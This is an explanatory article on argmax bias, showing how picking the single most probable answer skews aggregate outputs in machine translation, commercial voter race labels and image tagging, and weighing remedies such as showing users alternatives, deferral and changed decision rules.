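# Showing users a model's possible outputs instead of forcing one automatic answer

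## How predicted probabilities become a single answer

A predictive model estimates how likely each possible answer is. Most products built on these models show people only the most likely answer and discard the rest of the estimate. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because the pronoun "o" has no gender. A machine translation system that must produce a single English sentence with "he" or "she" has to choose a gender that the Turkish doesn't specify.

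For years, Google Translate offered only one translation per query, and its output leaned masculine for "doctor" and "strong" and feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful", as Kuczmarski (2018) reported for Google in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*. Google then began to show both the masculine and feminine English translations when a query left gender ambiguous. Johnson (2018) estimated in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that about 10% of Turkish queries are ambiguous in this way.

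When a translation system uses "he" for a doctor whose gender the source doesn't specify, it is guessing, and the guess may well be right. But if it guesses the same way every time the sentence comes up, every doctor in its output is a man, even though no single translation looks wrong.

### From probabilities to an answer

Suppose a translation model gives "he is a doctor" 60% and "she is a doctor" 40%. These are its predicted probabilities: one number for each possible answer to one case, summing to one. Discretisation is the step that turns those numbers into one definite output, here a printed sentence, and a decision rule is the procedure that performs the step. The usual procedure is the argmax rule, which always picks the answer with the highest predicted probability. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, write it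 as

ŷ = arg max over y of q(y, x)

where x is the input, q(y, x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y, and ŷ is the answer that comes out. With 60% against 40%, ŷ is "he is a doctor".

In real translation, the possible answers are whole sentences, far too many to list, so systems usually use beam search. This method builds a sentence word by word, keeps a handful of the best partial versions at each step, and outputs the highest-scoring final version. The result approximates the argmax rule. Chatbots often choose words partly at random instead, but each user still sees only one text.

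The argmax rule gives the most correct answers that can be expected without more information, provided the probabilities are right. In this example, "he" is correct in 60 cases out of 100 and "she" in 40, so the rule picks "he". Given 1,000 such sentences, the system prints "he" every time, although the probabilities imply that about 400 of them refer to women. Dong and colleagues call the average of the predicted probabilities over all cases the aggregate posterior, which here is 60% "he" and 40% "she". Argmax bias is the gap between how often the argmax rule gives an answer and how often the probabilities imply that the answer is right. For "he", the gap is 100% minus 60%, or 40 percentage points.

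All of this assumes that the probabilities can be trusted, which is usually tested by checking the model's calibration. If a model gave a probability of 70% to 200 answers in all, and 140 of them were right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 110 were right, its "70%" means 55%. In symbols, a calibrated model satisfies Pr(Y = y | q(y, x) = c) = c for every probability c that it assigns, where Y is the true answer.

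A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between individual cases. For example, if it assigns every Turkish doctor a 60% probability of being a man, it is perfectly calibrated on those doctors if 60% of them were men.

### Two sources of error

A skewed set of answers can therefore come from wrong probabilities, from the step that turns probabilities into answers, or from both. Simple arithmetic separates them:

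output share − true share = (aggregate posterior − true share) + (output share − aggregate posterior)

The bracket after the equals sign measures how far the model's expectations are from the truth, and the last bracket measures what discretisation added. Suppose 40% of the doctors Turkish writers had in mind were women, and a model assigns the same probability to "she" in every sentence.

| Probability of "she" | Share of output with "she" | Error from the probabilities | Error from the argmax rule |
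|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0 points | −40 points |
| 25% | 0% | −15 points | −25 points |
| 55% | 100% | +15 points | +45 points |

The models that give a 25% and a 40% probability that a doctor is a woman produce identical text, so correcting the estimate from 25% to the true 40% would change nothing users see. A model at 55% is no further from the truth than one at 25%, yet it makes every doctor in the output a woman. The argmax rule always selects the most probable answer, so a large change in probability has no effect if the same answer stays most probable, while a small change can switch every output if a different answer becomes most probable.

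Real data show the same split. Dong and colleagues examined a commercial file of American voters in which a vendor had predicted each person's race or ethnicity. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the vendor's labels counted 28.2% fewer Black voters than the voters' own statements. Wrong probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall and the argmax rule for 11.9. For Asian voters, the probabilities overcounted the group by 10.8%, but the argmax rule then lowered the count by 30.9 points, leaving an undercount of about 20%. An auditor who looked only at the final labels would conclude that the model underestimates Asian voters and would try to raise probabilities that are already too high.

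Better data or an adjustment to the model's scores can correct the probabilities, but Dong and colleagues prove that calibration alone does not remove argmax bias. That bias shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous input

Whether more data would help also depends on why the model is uncertain. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is then used on a language with little written material. More text in that language would reduce the uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatoric when no further information would reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, where a forecast of heads has a 50% chance of being right however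 much training data the model has.

A model's uncertainty can come from an ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model could hold every sports result from that year and still be unable to identify which championship the person meant. The paper concludes that ambiguity is a reason to ask for clarification or abstain, while missing knowledge is a reason to hedge, use an outside tool or improve the model.

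Showing people several answers is useful when they know enough to choose between them. Someone translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" very likely knows who the doctor is and can quickly choose between "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Someone who asks an obscure factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so showing them four candidates may only pass on the model's ignorance.

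*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model of a situation and epistemic in another. A translator given only three Turkish words cannot determine the doctor's gender. If it is also given the previous paragraph, which may include the doctor's name, it may be able to infer the gender. Asking the user is another way to give the translator more information.

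Translation systems can be good at inferring gender from context and still handle ambiguity badly. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested systems on 3,950 sentences in six languages without grammatical gender, including Turkish. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose the right pronoun in 89% of the sentences whose context made the gender clear. It scored only 36% over the whole set, because it got almost none of the sentences that called for a neutral translation. The answer key for those sentences used "one", as in "one is happy", which few English speakers would write, so the low score may partly reflect an odd convention. That convention does less to explain why GPT-4 and Google Translate chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in sentences about leadership and professional success. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same masculine default in two newer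 systems that translate from English into a language with more gender marking.

Printed translations alone cannot show whether the argmax rule or the probabilities produced that default. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) took English sentences that differed only in the pronoun ("he", "she" or "they"), drew 128 random translations of each from two widely used translation models, and measured how much the translations varied. A good model's translations should vary more for "they", which leaves the gender open. Both models met this expectation when translating into Ukrainian and Russian. In Spanish and French, where the models translated better overall, the translations varied less for "they" than for "he" or "she". For one of the models, OPUS-MT, the Spanish score was 1.12 on ambiguous sentences and 1.23 on clear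 ones.

One sentence described a mechanic who called to say that "they had completed the repair". OPUS-MT always made the mechanic masculine in all four languages. When the researchers applied a technique meant to remove gender associations from the model, the Ukrainian translations all became feminine, while the Spanish, French and Russian ones stayed masculine.

A model's probabilities can strongly favor one reading of an ambiguous input, which limits the simplest remedy, a menu of the model's most likely outputs. Such a menu would have offered the user several phrasings, all with a male mechanic. Showing the alternatives works only if the model gives them some probability or the designers find another way to generate them.

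Ambiguity also makes calibration harder to define. Imagine that ten people label an unclear photograph, and seven choose "wolf" and three choose "dog". Developers commonly record only the majority vote, so this photograph and others like it are labelled "wolf", and the disagreement is lost before any model makes a prediction. A model calibrated to those labels would give "wolf" a probability of 100%, even though only 70% of the people chose it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) examines how this affects temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts one number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Under simplifying assumptions, tuning that number on majority votes makes the model more confident than tuning it on the annotators' actual split, and the error tends to grow as the annotators disagree more.

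### Where the proposal came from

Researchers in several fields noticed the skew separately. Dong and colleagues review this history in the *Supplementary Material for "Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction"*. They mention a 2017 study of image labelling in which most of the people cooking in the training pictures were women, and the predicted labels named women even more often. A 2018 paper on recommendations considered a viewer who likes horror films 70% of the time and comedies 30% of the time but is recommended only horror.

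*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study of the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in previews, named the effect "argmax bias". The term covers more than a gap between two percentages because it includes amplification by the social network. A few posts reach most of the audience, and everyone who sees one of them sees the same automatic choice. Viewers never learn that there was a close second, and may take the chosen output for a fact about the subject. Yee and colleagues left the exact measurement to later work. Dong and colleagues use a narrower definition that is easier to compute but leaves out this amplification. As possible fixes, Yee and colleagues suggested drawing the output at random in proportion to the model's scores, or letting the user select among the candidates.

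Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recommended user choice more generally in a Twitter thread the same year, which the supplement quotes. He knew of no effective technical fix for the argmax problem, but thought that showing users the possible outputs and asking them to choose was a really good way to handle a model's uncertainty. He wrote that designers very rarely do this because it goes against "the mantra of frictionless design".

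Frictionless design means removing steps and decisions between a person and a result. According to a Quartz article, *Don't Make Me Think* is both the title of a core textbook for interface designers and a motto of the profession, and an approach called anticipatory design aims for products in which the customer never makes a choice. The article also notes that shortcuts and auto-complete can push people into snap judgements.

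Narayanan's explanation is plausible, but it is an opinion from a thread, not a study, and professional habit is probably only part of the reason. Asking users to choose also slows them down. If about 10% of Turkish queries are ambiguous, a translator that always asked about gender would ask unnecessarily 90% of the time, so someone first has to build a reliable ambiguity detector. For some tasks, no suitable person is available to choose. The voter file that Dong and colleagues analysed holds more than 261 million records, and no vendor will ask each of those people to select from a list.

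Dong and colleagues accept the recommendation where it is practical. Their non-technical solution is to delay the decision or delegate it to a human, since a system that makes no discrete decision cannot have the problems discretisation causes. But they think technical fixes are often necessary as well, and describe a family of methods that "intervene at the decision point" by changing how the model's scores become labels without changing the model itself. They and Narayanan disagree about whether an effective technical fix exists.

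Narayanan (2026) has since argued, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to the people it affects. He thinks researchers should study the whole organisation around the algorithm, including explanations and the chance to appeal. The essay is about decisions such as bail, hiring and welfare, where the person with the most at stake is seldom the one using the system. For those decisions it matters who chooses among the possible outputs, because showing them to a caseworker gives the applicant no say.

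### Three responses

A system can show several likely answers and let the user pick. The evidence for this approach comes from products that have used it and from controlled experiments in which people answer questions while seeing a model's list of candidate answers.

Deferral passes an uncertain case to a human instead of deciding it automatically. The evidence on deferral includes trials and records from working services, where the results include staff time and delay.

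Changing the decision rule replaces argmax with another automatic procedure. Researchers support this change mostly with proofs and with calculations on data with known answers, such as the North Carolina voter records. These methods can establish how accurate and how skewed a set of labels is, but not whether users shown the possible outputs would have chosen better, because no users are involved.

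## Why a better model can still give skewed answers

The argmax rule can skew a set of answers even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose a campaign wants to know which of 1,000 voters are Black, and has a calibrated model that estimates the probability from each voter's name and address. The model gives 600 voters a 10% chance, 300 voters a 40% chance and 100 voters an 80% chance.

| Voters | Probability of being Black | Expected Black voters | Argmax label | Expected correct labels |
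|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 60 | Not Black | 540 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 | Not Black | 180 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | Black | 80 |
| 1,000 | | 260 | 100 labelled Black | 800 |

The model's probabilities add up to 260 Black voters, or 26% of the total, but the argmax rule labels only 100 voters as Black, or 10%. That is a skew of −16 percentage points, even though each label is the best available guess and 80% of the labels are correct.

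The count is skewed because most of the errors run in the same direction. The rule labels 180 Black voters "not Black" and only 20 other voters "Black", so the count is 160 too low. Most of this shortfall comes from the 300 voters with a 40% chance of being Black. The rule labels them all "not Black", as it would if they had no chance of being Black, and so leaves out about 120 Black voters.

### How large the skew can be

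Dong and colleagues measure bias against a reference distribution, meaning the shares that someone chooses as the standard for the labels. For argmax bias, the reference is the aggregate posterior:

bias(y) = share of cases labelled y − average of q(y, x) over all cases

In the example, the bias is −0.16 for "Black" and +0.16 for "not Black". Their first theorem compares this number with the model's mean absolute error, or MAE, which is the probability that the model fails to give to the true answer, averaged over all cases:

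MAE = average of 1 − q(true answer, x)

If the model gives a voter a 40% chance of being Black, the error is 0.6 if the voter is Black and 0.4 if not. The expected error is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.18 for a voter at 10% and 0.32 for a voter at 80%. Weighting these errors by group size gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.284.

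Theorem 1 states that for any calibrated model under the argmax rule, bias(y) ≤ MAE for every answer y. In the voter example, the bias is 0.16 and the MAE is 0.284. The bound is tight, meaning that the bias equals the MAE in some cases.

The proof rearranges the predictions into a worst case, in which every prediction is either certain or 50%. In the voter example, the 600 voters at 10% become 480 who are certainly not Black and 120 at 50%, which keeps the expected number of Black voters among them at 60. Likewise, the 300 voters at 40% become 60 who are certainly not Black and 240 at 50%, and the 100 at 80% become 60 who are certainly Black and 40 at 50%.

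The model's predictions are now certain for 600 voters and evenly split for 400, and its probabilities still add up to 260 Black voters. If ties go to "not Black", the rule labels only 60 people Black, so the skew grows from 16 to 20 points. The MAE is zero for the certain cases and 0.5 for the split ones, so overall it falls from 0.284 to 0.20, which equals the skew. Any calibrated predictions can be rearranged in this way without reducing the skew or raising the MAE, so the original skew cannot have exceeded the original MAE. For more than two answers, Dong and colleagues repeat the step on groups of cases, and "evenly split" then means split evenly among all the answers that are still possible.

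A shorter argument gives the same bound. Only wrong labels can cause an answer to be overcounted, so the overcount is at most the share of wrong labels expected from the model's probabilities. That share never exceeds the MAE, because a case's chance of a wrong label is 1 − max q, its expected absolute error is 1 − Σq², and Σq² never exceeds max q. In the example, the overcount is 0.16, the expected share of wrong labels is 0.20, and the MAE is 0.284.

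Undercounts also come only from wrong labels, so the same limit applies to them. In their *Supplementary Material*, Dong and colleagues derive a looser limit for undercounts, K − 1 times the MAE for K possible answers, and conjecture that a tighter one exists, which this shorter argument proves.

These limits are in percentage points of the whole population, so they do little to protect small groups. If a calibrated model's labels are 95% accurate, the argmax rule shifts no group's share by more than five points, but a group that makes up 4% of the population could still be missing from the labels entirely. Dong and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation with six groups, the smallest making up about 3% of the cases. When the data carried little information, the smaller groups were missing from the output.

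### What the bound leaves open

Theorem 1 limits how large the skew can be but does not determine its size. Suppose a model gives 500 voters a 70% chance of being Black and another 500 a 30% chance. The argmax rule labels the first 500 Black, so half of all the voters get that label, which matches the share implied by the model's probabilities. The skew is zero because the errors in the two groups cancel, even though the MAE is 0.42.

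Now suppose new data let the model split the 500 voters at 70% into 250 who are certainly Black and 250 with a 40% chance of being Black. The improved model is still calibrated, its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, and its MAE falls to 0.33. But the rule now labels only 250 of the 1,000 voters Black, although the model's probabilities still add up to 500, so the skew goes from zero to −25 points.

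Greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible skew, but not necessarily the actual skew. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, likewise note that a model with perfect accuracy has no bias amplification, but that accuracy and amplification do not always move together. Only perfect accuracy guarantees zero skew, and no model can be perfectly accurate on a sentence such as the Turkish "o bir doktor", which doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

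Labels can also give the right total while badly distorting the differences between groups. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose past records show that it hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. Half of the applicants are women. A model that knows only gender gives each woman a 49% chance of being hired and each man a 51% chance, so a rule that hires anyone at 50% or above takes every man and no woman. The company still hires half of all applicants, so the overall skew is zero, but the gap between men's and women's hiring rates has grown from 2 percentage points to 100.

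Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement as a decision (0 or 1) minus the probability behind it. It is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions equals the gap in probabilities plus the gap in margin complements, which here is 2 + 98 = 100 points. Rounding can also hide a gap. If the probabilities were 55% for women and 95% for men, the company would hire everyone, and the 40-point gap would not show in the decisions.

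Narayanan has described a toy exercise in which a model attaches several labels to each case and the correlation between the labels jumps. To build a simple version, suppose a model tags photographs by room and by the gender of the person in them. Half of the photographs show kitchens, and the model always recognises a kitchen, but the faces are blurred, so it can only guess gender from the room. If 51% of the people in kitchens and 49% of those elsewhere are women, the correlation between "kitchen" and "woman" is 0.02. The argmax rule tags everyone in a kitchen as a woman and everyone else as a man, so the correlation in the output is 1. If the two percentages swap places, a change of two percentage points that most people wouldn't notice, the correlation in the output becomes −1.

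### Skew learned in training

Researchers also use the term "bias amplification" for skew that enters earlier, while a model is learning its probabilities. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) separates this from skew at the decision. The paper first considers the best possible classifier for two overlapping groups of data, so that any skew can't come from flawed training. If the groups overlap heavily and one makes up 75% of the cases, this classifier gives the majority answer almost every time, but it has no skew if the groups are the same size. The researchers found the same pattern in real data. In a diabetes dataset where 66% of people had the more common answer, a simple classifier gave that answer for about 74% of them.

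Leino and colleagues then trained classifiers on artificial data in which both answers were equally common, so the best possible classifier would have had no skew. Each answer had one strong clue in its favor, and many faint clues all pointed to the same answer. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting it step by step to reduce its error, gave the faint clues too much weight when training examples were scarce. Together, these clues skewed predictions toward one answer, though the effect weakened as the training set grew. This kind of skew is a flaw in the model that developers can remove without losing accuracy. The researchers deleted overvalued clues from an image model that predicted whether people would call a face attractive, which removed 95% of the skew in its predictions.

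More recent theory explains why training tends to favor majorities. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that learns from a large group and a small one. Almost any adjustment that reduces the total error also reduces the large group's error, so training first finds a solution that fits the majority alone. The solution that fits both groups is very close, but the error decreases so gradually between the two that training takes a long time to reach it. In an image experiment with a minority of about 3%, moving from the first solution to the second took an average of 469 passes through the data, although their parameters differed by only 0.6%.

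Training for longer is not always better. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare a single model trained on two groups with separate models for each. They say that amplification occurs when the gap between the groups' errors is larger under the shared model. This can happen even if the groups are the same size, and in their setting, stopping training early can prevent it. They also find gaps that a larger model does not close. Their mathematics covers simplified, linear models, and they measure differences in error, not in how often each answer appears, so the two papers don't contradict each other. *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, a controlled study with artificial biases, also found that amplification varied greatly during training.

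Some skew that seems to come from training comes from how a model's scores are turned into answers. In a 2017 study of image labelling, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly a model exaggerated links between gender and 66 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They reduced the amplification score from 0.040 to 0.021 by placing constraints on the whole set of predictions. Wang and Russakovsky later reanalysed the case and noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Without retraining the model, they moved the cutoff for "man" until the shares matched, and the score fell to 0.001.

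That is good evidence that much of the measured amplification came from the cutoff, but the score is a poor measure. It averages over objects, so positive and negative values can cancel, and Wang and Russakovsky show that it sometimes has the wrong sign. They prefer to measure separately how gender affects the object label and how the object affects the gender label. For example, the model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, but when a picture did contain a keyboard, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time, against a true figure of 70%. The amplification for keyboards therefore came from the gender labels rather than the keyboard detector, so the gender labels needed fixing.

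Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to decide what to fix. They divide a model's error into three parts, using "bias" in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field:

- Bias is error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the pattern, and a more flexible model can reduce it.
- Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and more examples can reduce it.
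- Noise is error that even the best possible model would make with the same information, and only new kinds of information can reduce it.

If nobody could extract better probabilities from names and addresses, all 200 errors in the voter example are noise. Asking the voters would reduce these errors, but using a larger model or another million voter records would not. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their error rates without new information, unless someone deliberately makes it worse for one group. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between ethnic groups.

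### When accuracy settles the matter

Dong and colleagues prove that no other rule can be expected to be more accurate than the argmax rule when the probabilities are the best available. Leino and colleagues call the skew of an optimal classifier unavoidable, because any attempt to reduce it lowers accuracy.

The most likely answer is the best one to give when each decision stands alone and all errors are equally serious. A patient needs the most likely diagnosis, not a less likely one that makes the hospital's totals accurate. Chen and colleagues consider it ethically unjustifiable to randomise predictions for fairness in clinical tasks such as scoring illness severity.

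The best rule for a single case depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the campaign is sending leaflets to Black voters and thinks that missing one is four times as bad as wasting a leaflet. It should then send leaflets to everyone whose probability of being Black is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which means 400 people. This is a sensible mailing list, but the campaign can't use the same labels to count Black voters, because there are only 260.

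Statisticians have long treated counting as a separate task from labelling. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) summarises a 2008 result by Forman, who proved that counting a classifier's labels gives a biased total whenever an answer is more or less common than in the training data. Forman also showed that correcting for the classifier's error rates can recover the total even if many individual labels are wrong.

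Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, show how much the choice of cutoff for assigning labels can matter. Their classifier looks for appeals to 19 values, such as security or achievement, in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. They compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. With the usual cutoff of 50%, it found 39% too few appeals. With a cutoff chosen to maximise macro-F1, a standard score for the quality of individual labels, it found 28% too many. Cutoffs chosen to reproduce how often the experts used each label brought the total within 1% of the experts', but macro-F1 was the same, so a researcher comparing only that score would miss the improvement.

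A correct total still doesn't guarantee a correct comparison between groups, which is what most audits are after. Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier finds half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It reports 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news. The average is nearly right, but a difference of 8 points has shrunk to 3.6. In general, if the error rates are the same in both groups,

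measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true difference

In the voter example, the argmax rule correctly labels 80 of the 260 Black voters (31%) and wrongly labels 20 of the other 740 voters as Black (3%). If those rates held in two counties where the Black share of voters differed by 10 percentage points, the labels would show a difference of about 3 points, and an auditor might conclude that the counties were nearly alike.

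Using the probabilities directly avoids discretisation, but the results can still be skewed. When Yeste and Rosso averaged calibrated probabilities, they underestimated the differences between manifestos and news. They had calibrated the classifier on all the text together, and a model can be right on average while overestimating one group and underestimating another. Corrections based on overall error rates instead inflated some differences, by up to 3.9-fold. Both methods needed checking against expert labels from the groups being compared.

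Expected accuracy also doesn't show who the errors affect. In the voter example, 69% of Black voters get the wrong label, compared with 3% of everyone else, but accuracy would still be 80% if the errors were spread evenly. The problem gets worse when a system gives everyone the same guess, because its errors don't average out as more people use it.

### When answers become training data

The skew can grow further if a model's answers end up in its successor's training data. Google's researchers watermarked the output of their translation system to keep it from learning from its own translations. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention this precaution in *Data Feedback Loops* and study what can happen without it.

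One example uses photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. The argmax rule labels every new photograph "nurse". If people label 20% of the new photographs correctly and the model labels the other 80%, the share of "nurse" labels is 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8, or 93%. Doctors fall from a third of the labels to 7%. A model that drew its labels at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would keep the share of nurses at two thirds.

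In their general version, people label m new examples in each round, the current model labels k more, and developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. Suppose each new model's answers differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure of skew, and that this limit doesn't grow as the data accumulate. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total skew then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

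however many rounds take place. If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ. Fresh human labels therefore keep the loop from running away, provided that each model stays close to its data. The argmax rule gives no such assurance. In the nurse example δ is a third, and five times a third is more than 100%, so the limit is useless.

Their experiments suggest that the first model can skew the labels more than the feedback loop does. From a collection of photographs of everyday activities, they chose the activities with mostly women, who made up 70% of the labels overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, an increase of 20 points. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half, so the feedback added at most seven points. For activities with mostly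 men, the labels shifted towards men, so a count across all activities could have hidden much of the change.

A second image experiment went far better. Half of the pictures showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share of "dog" answers had risen by less than one percentage point, while the growing dataset made the model more accurate. This classifier also picked the most probable answer, but the pictures were easy to classify, which left little room for skew. That is part of the reason for the better result. Taori and Hashimoto also point to a conjecture about neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, including the exceptions. Among cases it cannot properly tell apart, such a network would tend to give each answer about as often as it appears in the training data. It would then behave rather like a model that answers at random in those proportions, even though it always gives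 the same answer to the same input.

The researchers tested this idea on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by repeatedly retraining it on text that was mostly its own output. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With beam search, which approximates the argmax rule, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text over 13 rounds. With random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers deliberately overtrained the model until it had nearly memorised its data, and kept using beam search, the final average was 0.8. But the overtrained model was much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 599 instead of 32. Few developers would accept that loss in exchange for less skewed answers.

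These experiments all assume that the model changes only the labels, and that people keep taking the same photographs and writing the same prompts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes self-fulfilling loops, in which decisions based on a prediction make the predicted outcome more common. If the hiring company in Plecko and Bareinboim's example rejected every woman, women might stop gaining the experience it looks for. Later records would then show a real difference in experience between male and female applicants, and a model trained on them could be perfectly calibrated.

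## What audits have measured in real systems

An auditor who has a system's labels and the probabilities behind them can compare the two to isolate the effect of the decision step. Comparing the labels with the truth measures total skew, which also includes any errors in the probabilities. In most audits, the auditor has only the final output and so can measure only total skew.

### Race in a commercial voter file

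Dong and colleagues studied a voter file from TargetSmart, a political data company, with 261.5 million records covering all 50 states and Washington, DC. For each person, the file gives a probability for each of five racial or ethnic groups and usually a single label. For part of the data, the researchers also had each person's true group. They confirmed that the labels follow the argmax rule, which picks the group with the highest probability. They applied the same rule to the people whom the vendor leaves "uncoded", about 3% of the North Carolina sample.

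In North Carolina, the labels could be checked against the race that 6.37 million voters had stated when they registered. This check excluded 2.3 million voters who had stated no race and about 139,000 who chose "other".

| Group | Share by voters' own statements | Share by average probability | Share by label | Error from the probabilities | Error from the argmax rule | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
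| Black | 22.7% | 19.0% | 16.3% | −16.3% | −11.9% | −28.2% |
| Hispanic | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | +1.7% | −16.6% | −14.9% |
| Asian | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | +10.8% | −30.9% | −20.1% |
| Native American | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | +64.4% | −96.7% | −32.3% |
| White | 71.4% | 74.4% | 78.9% | +4.2% | +6.3% | +10.5% |

The three error columns are percentages of each group's self-reported count, not of the electorate. About 1.45 million voters identified themselves as Black, and the vendor labeled more than 400,000 fewer voters as Black. Measured against the whole electorate, the shortfall is 6.4 percentage points.

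The two errors compound for Black voters but work in opposite directions for Asian and Native American voters. The model's probabilities imply 64% more Native American voters than there are, perhaps because it relies on distinctive surnames and on where people live. The argmax rule then removes more than that surplus, leaving an undercount. The rule undercounts the smallest groups most because few individuals have a very small group as their most likely answer. If the vendor corrected only its inflated probabilities for Native Americans, the undercount would probably get worse.

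Totals also hide errors that cancel each other out. According to the *Supplementary Material*, the labels miss 42% of Black voters and half of Native American voters, but only 5% of white voters. Of the people who did not call themselves white, 39% are labeled white. Overall accuracy is still 84% because most voters in the state are white and easy to label.

Most states don't publish voters' self-reported race, so for those states Dong and colleagues compared the labels with the vendor's probabilities. This comparison isolates the effect of turning probabilities into labels, but it doesn't show whether the final counts are right. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels included fewer people of color than the probabilities implied, and the gap tended to be larger in states with larger white majorities.

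The exceptions were Hawaii, New Mexico and Washington, DC. The largest group of voters is Asian in Hawaii and Black in DC, and the argmax rule overcounted both groups. This is good evidence that the rule favors whichever group is most common, rather than white people in particular. In New Mexico, however, the rule undercounted the largest group. This can happen when many members of that group have names and addresses that make another group slightly more likely.

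Within North Carolina, the argmax rule overstated the white share of mostly white counties, and in many parts of the state it labelled very few people as anything but white. Part of this comes from the model, which gives a Black voter in a white neighborhood a higher probability of being white than someone with the same name elsewhere. The rule then exaggerates the difference. A study that used these labels to examine how officials treat Black voters would mostly cover those with distinctive names who live in areas with large Black populations. It could easily miss discrimination against people who are a small minority where they live.

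The vendor's model may simply be poor, so Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis on public data for 4.2 million North Carolina voters, using three other sets of probabilities. Two came from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method that combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighborhood. One BISG version was close to calibrated for Black and white voters, but the argmax rule still undercounted Black voters.

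The other two sets of probabilities underestimated the number of white voters. The argmax rule increased that number, so the errors partly cancelled. With the BISG version based on census data, the averaged probabilities put about 6% of voters in the wrong group overall, and the labels only about 3%. An auditor checking only total skew would have seen little wrong with those labels, though each stage had a sizeable error. The results for the commercial file also held in South Carolina, in Florida and among all 39.7 million people in the file whose self-reported race was available.

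The skew matters most when someone uses the labels to study something else. The political scientists Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber found that estimates based on BISG labels wrongly showed Black turnout falling to below 10% as neighborhoods got richer. Each estimate is the number of votes cast by people labelled Black, divided by the known number of Black citizens of voting age. If the argmax rule labels many Black voters in an area "white", the numerator leaves out their votes but the denominator still includes them, which lowers the estimate.

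Argyle and Barber responded with a better model that also used facts such as party and age. Dong and colleagues rebuilt it and found that it helped, but a substantial gap remained when the argmax rule assigned the labels. When they instead counted a voter with a 60% probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black voter, the estimates nearly matched those from self-reported race. The test was favorable because they trained the rebuilt model on half of the North Carolina voters and tested it on the other half.

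Using probabilities instead of labels does not guarantee unbiased estimates. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports an exploratory check that added a language model's guesses about people's race to BISG. With guesses from Google's Gemini, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. The researchers then used the probabilities directly to estimate how white and Black voters differ in party registration and age. Every recalibrated version, with or without the language model, gave more biased estimates of both differences than the original BISG.

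### Gender in image labels

The best-known early audit of image labelling is *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Zhao and colleagues. In their training photographs, from the large MS-COCO collection, 86.6% of the object types appeared more often with men. The model strengthened the existing link between object and gender for about two thirds of the objects, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points overall. The increase averaged 8.1 points for objects where more than 70% of the people pictured with them were of the same gender, and was over 10 points for keyboards and computer mice.

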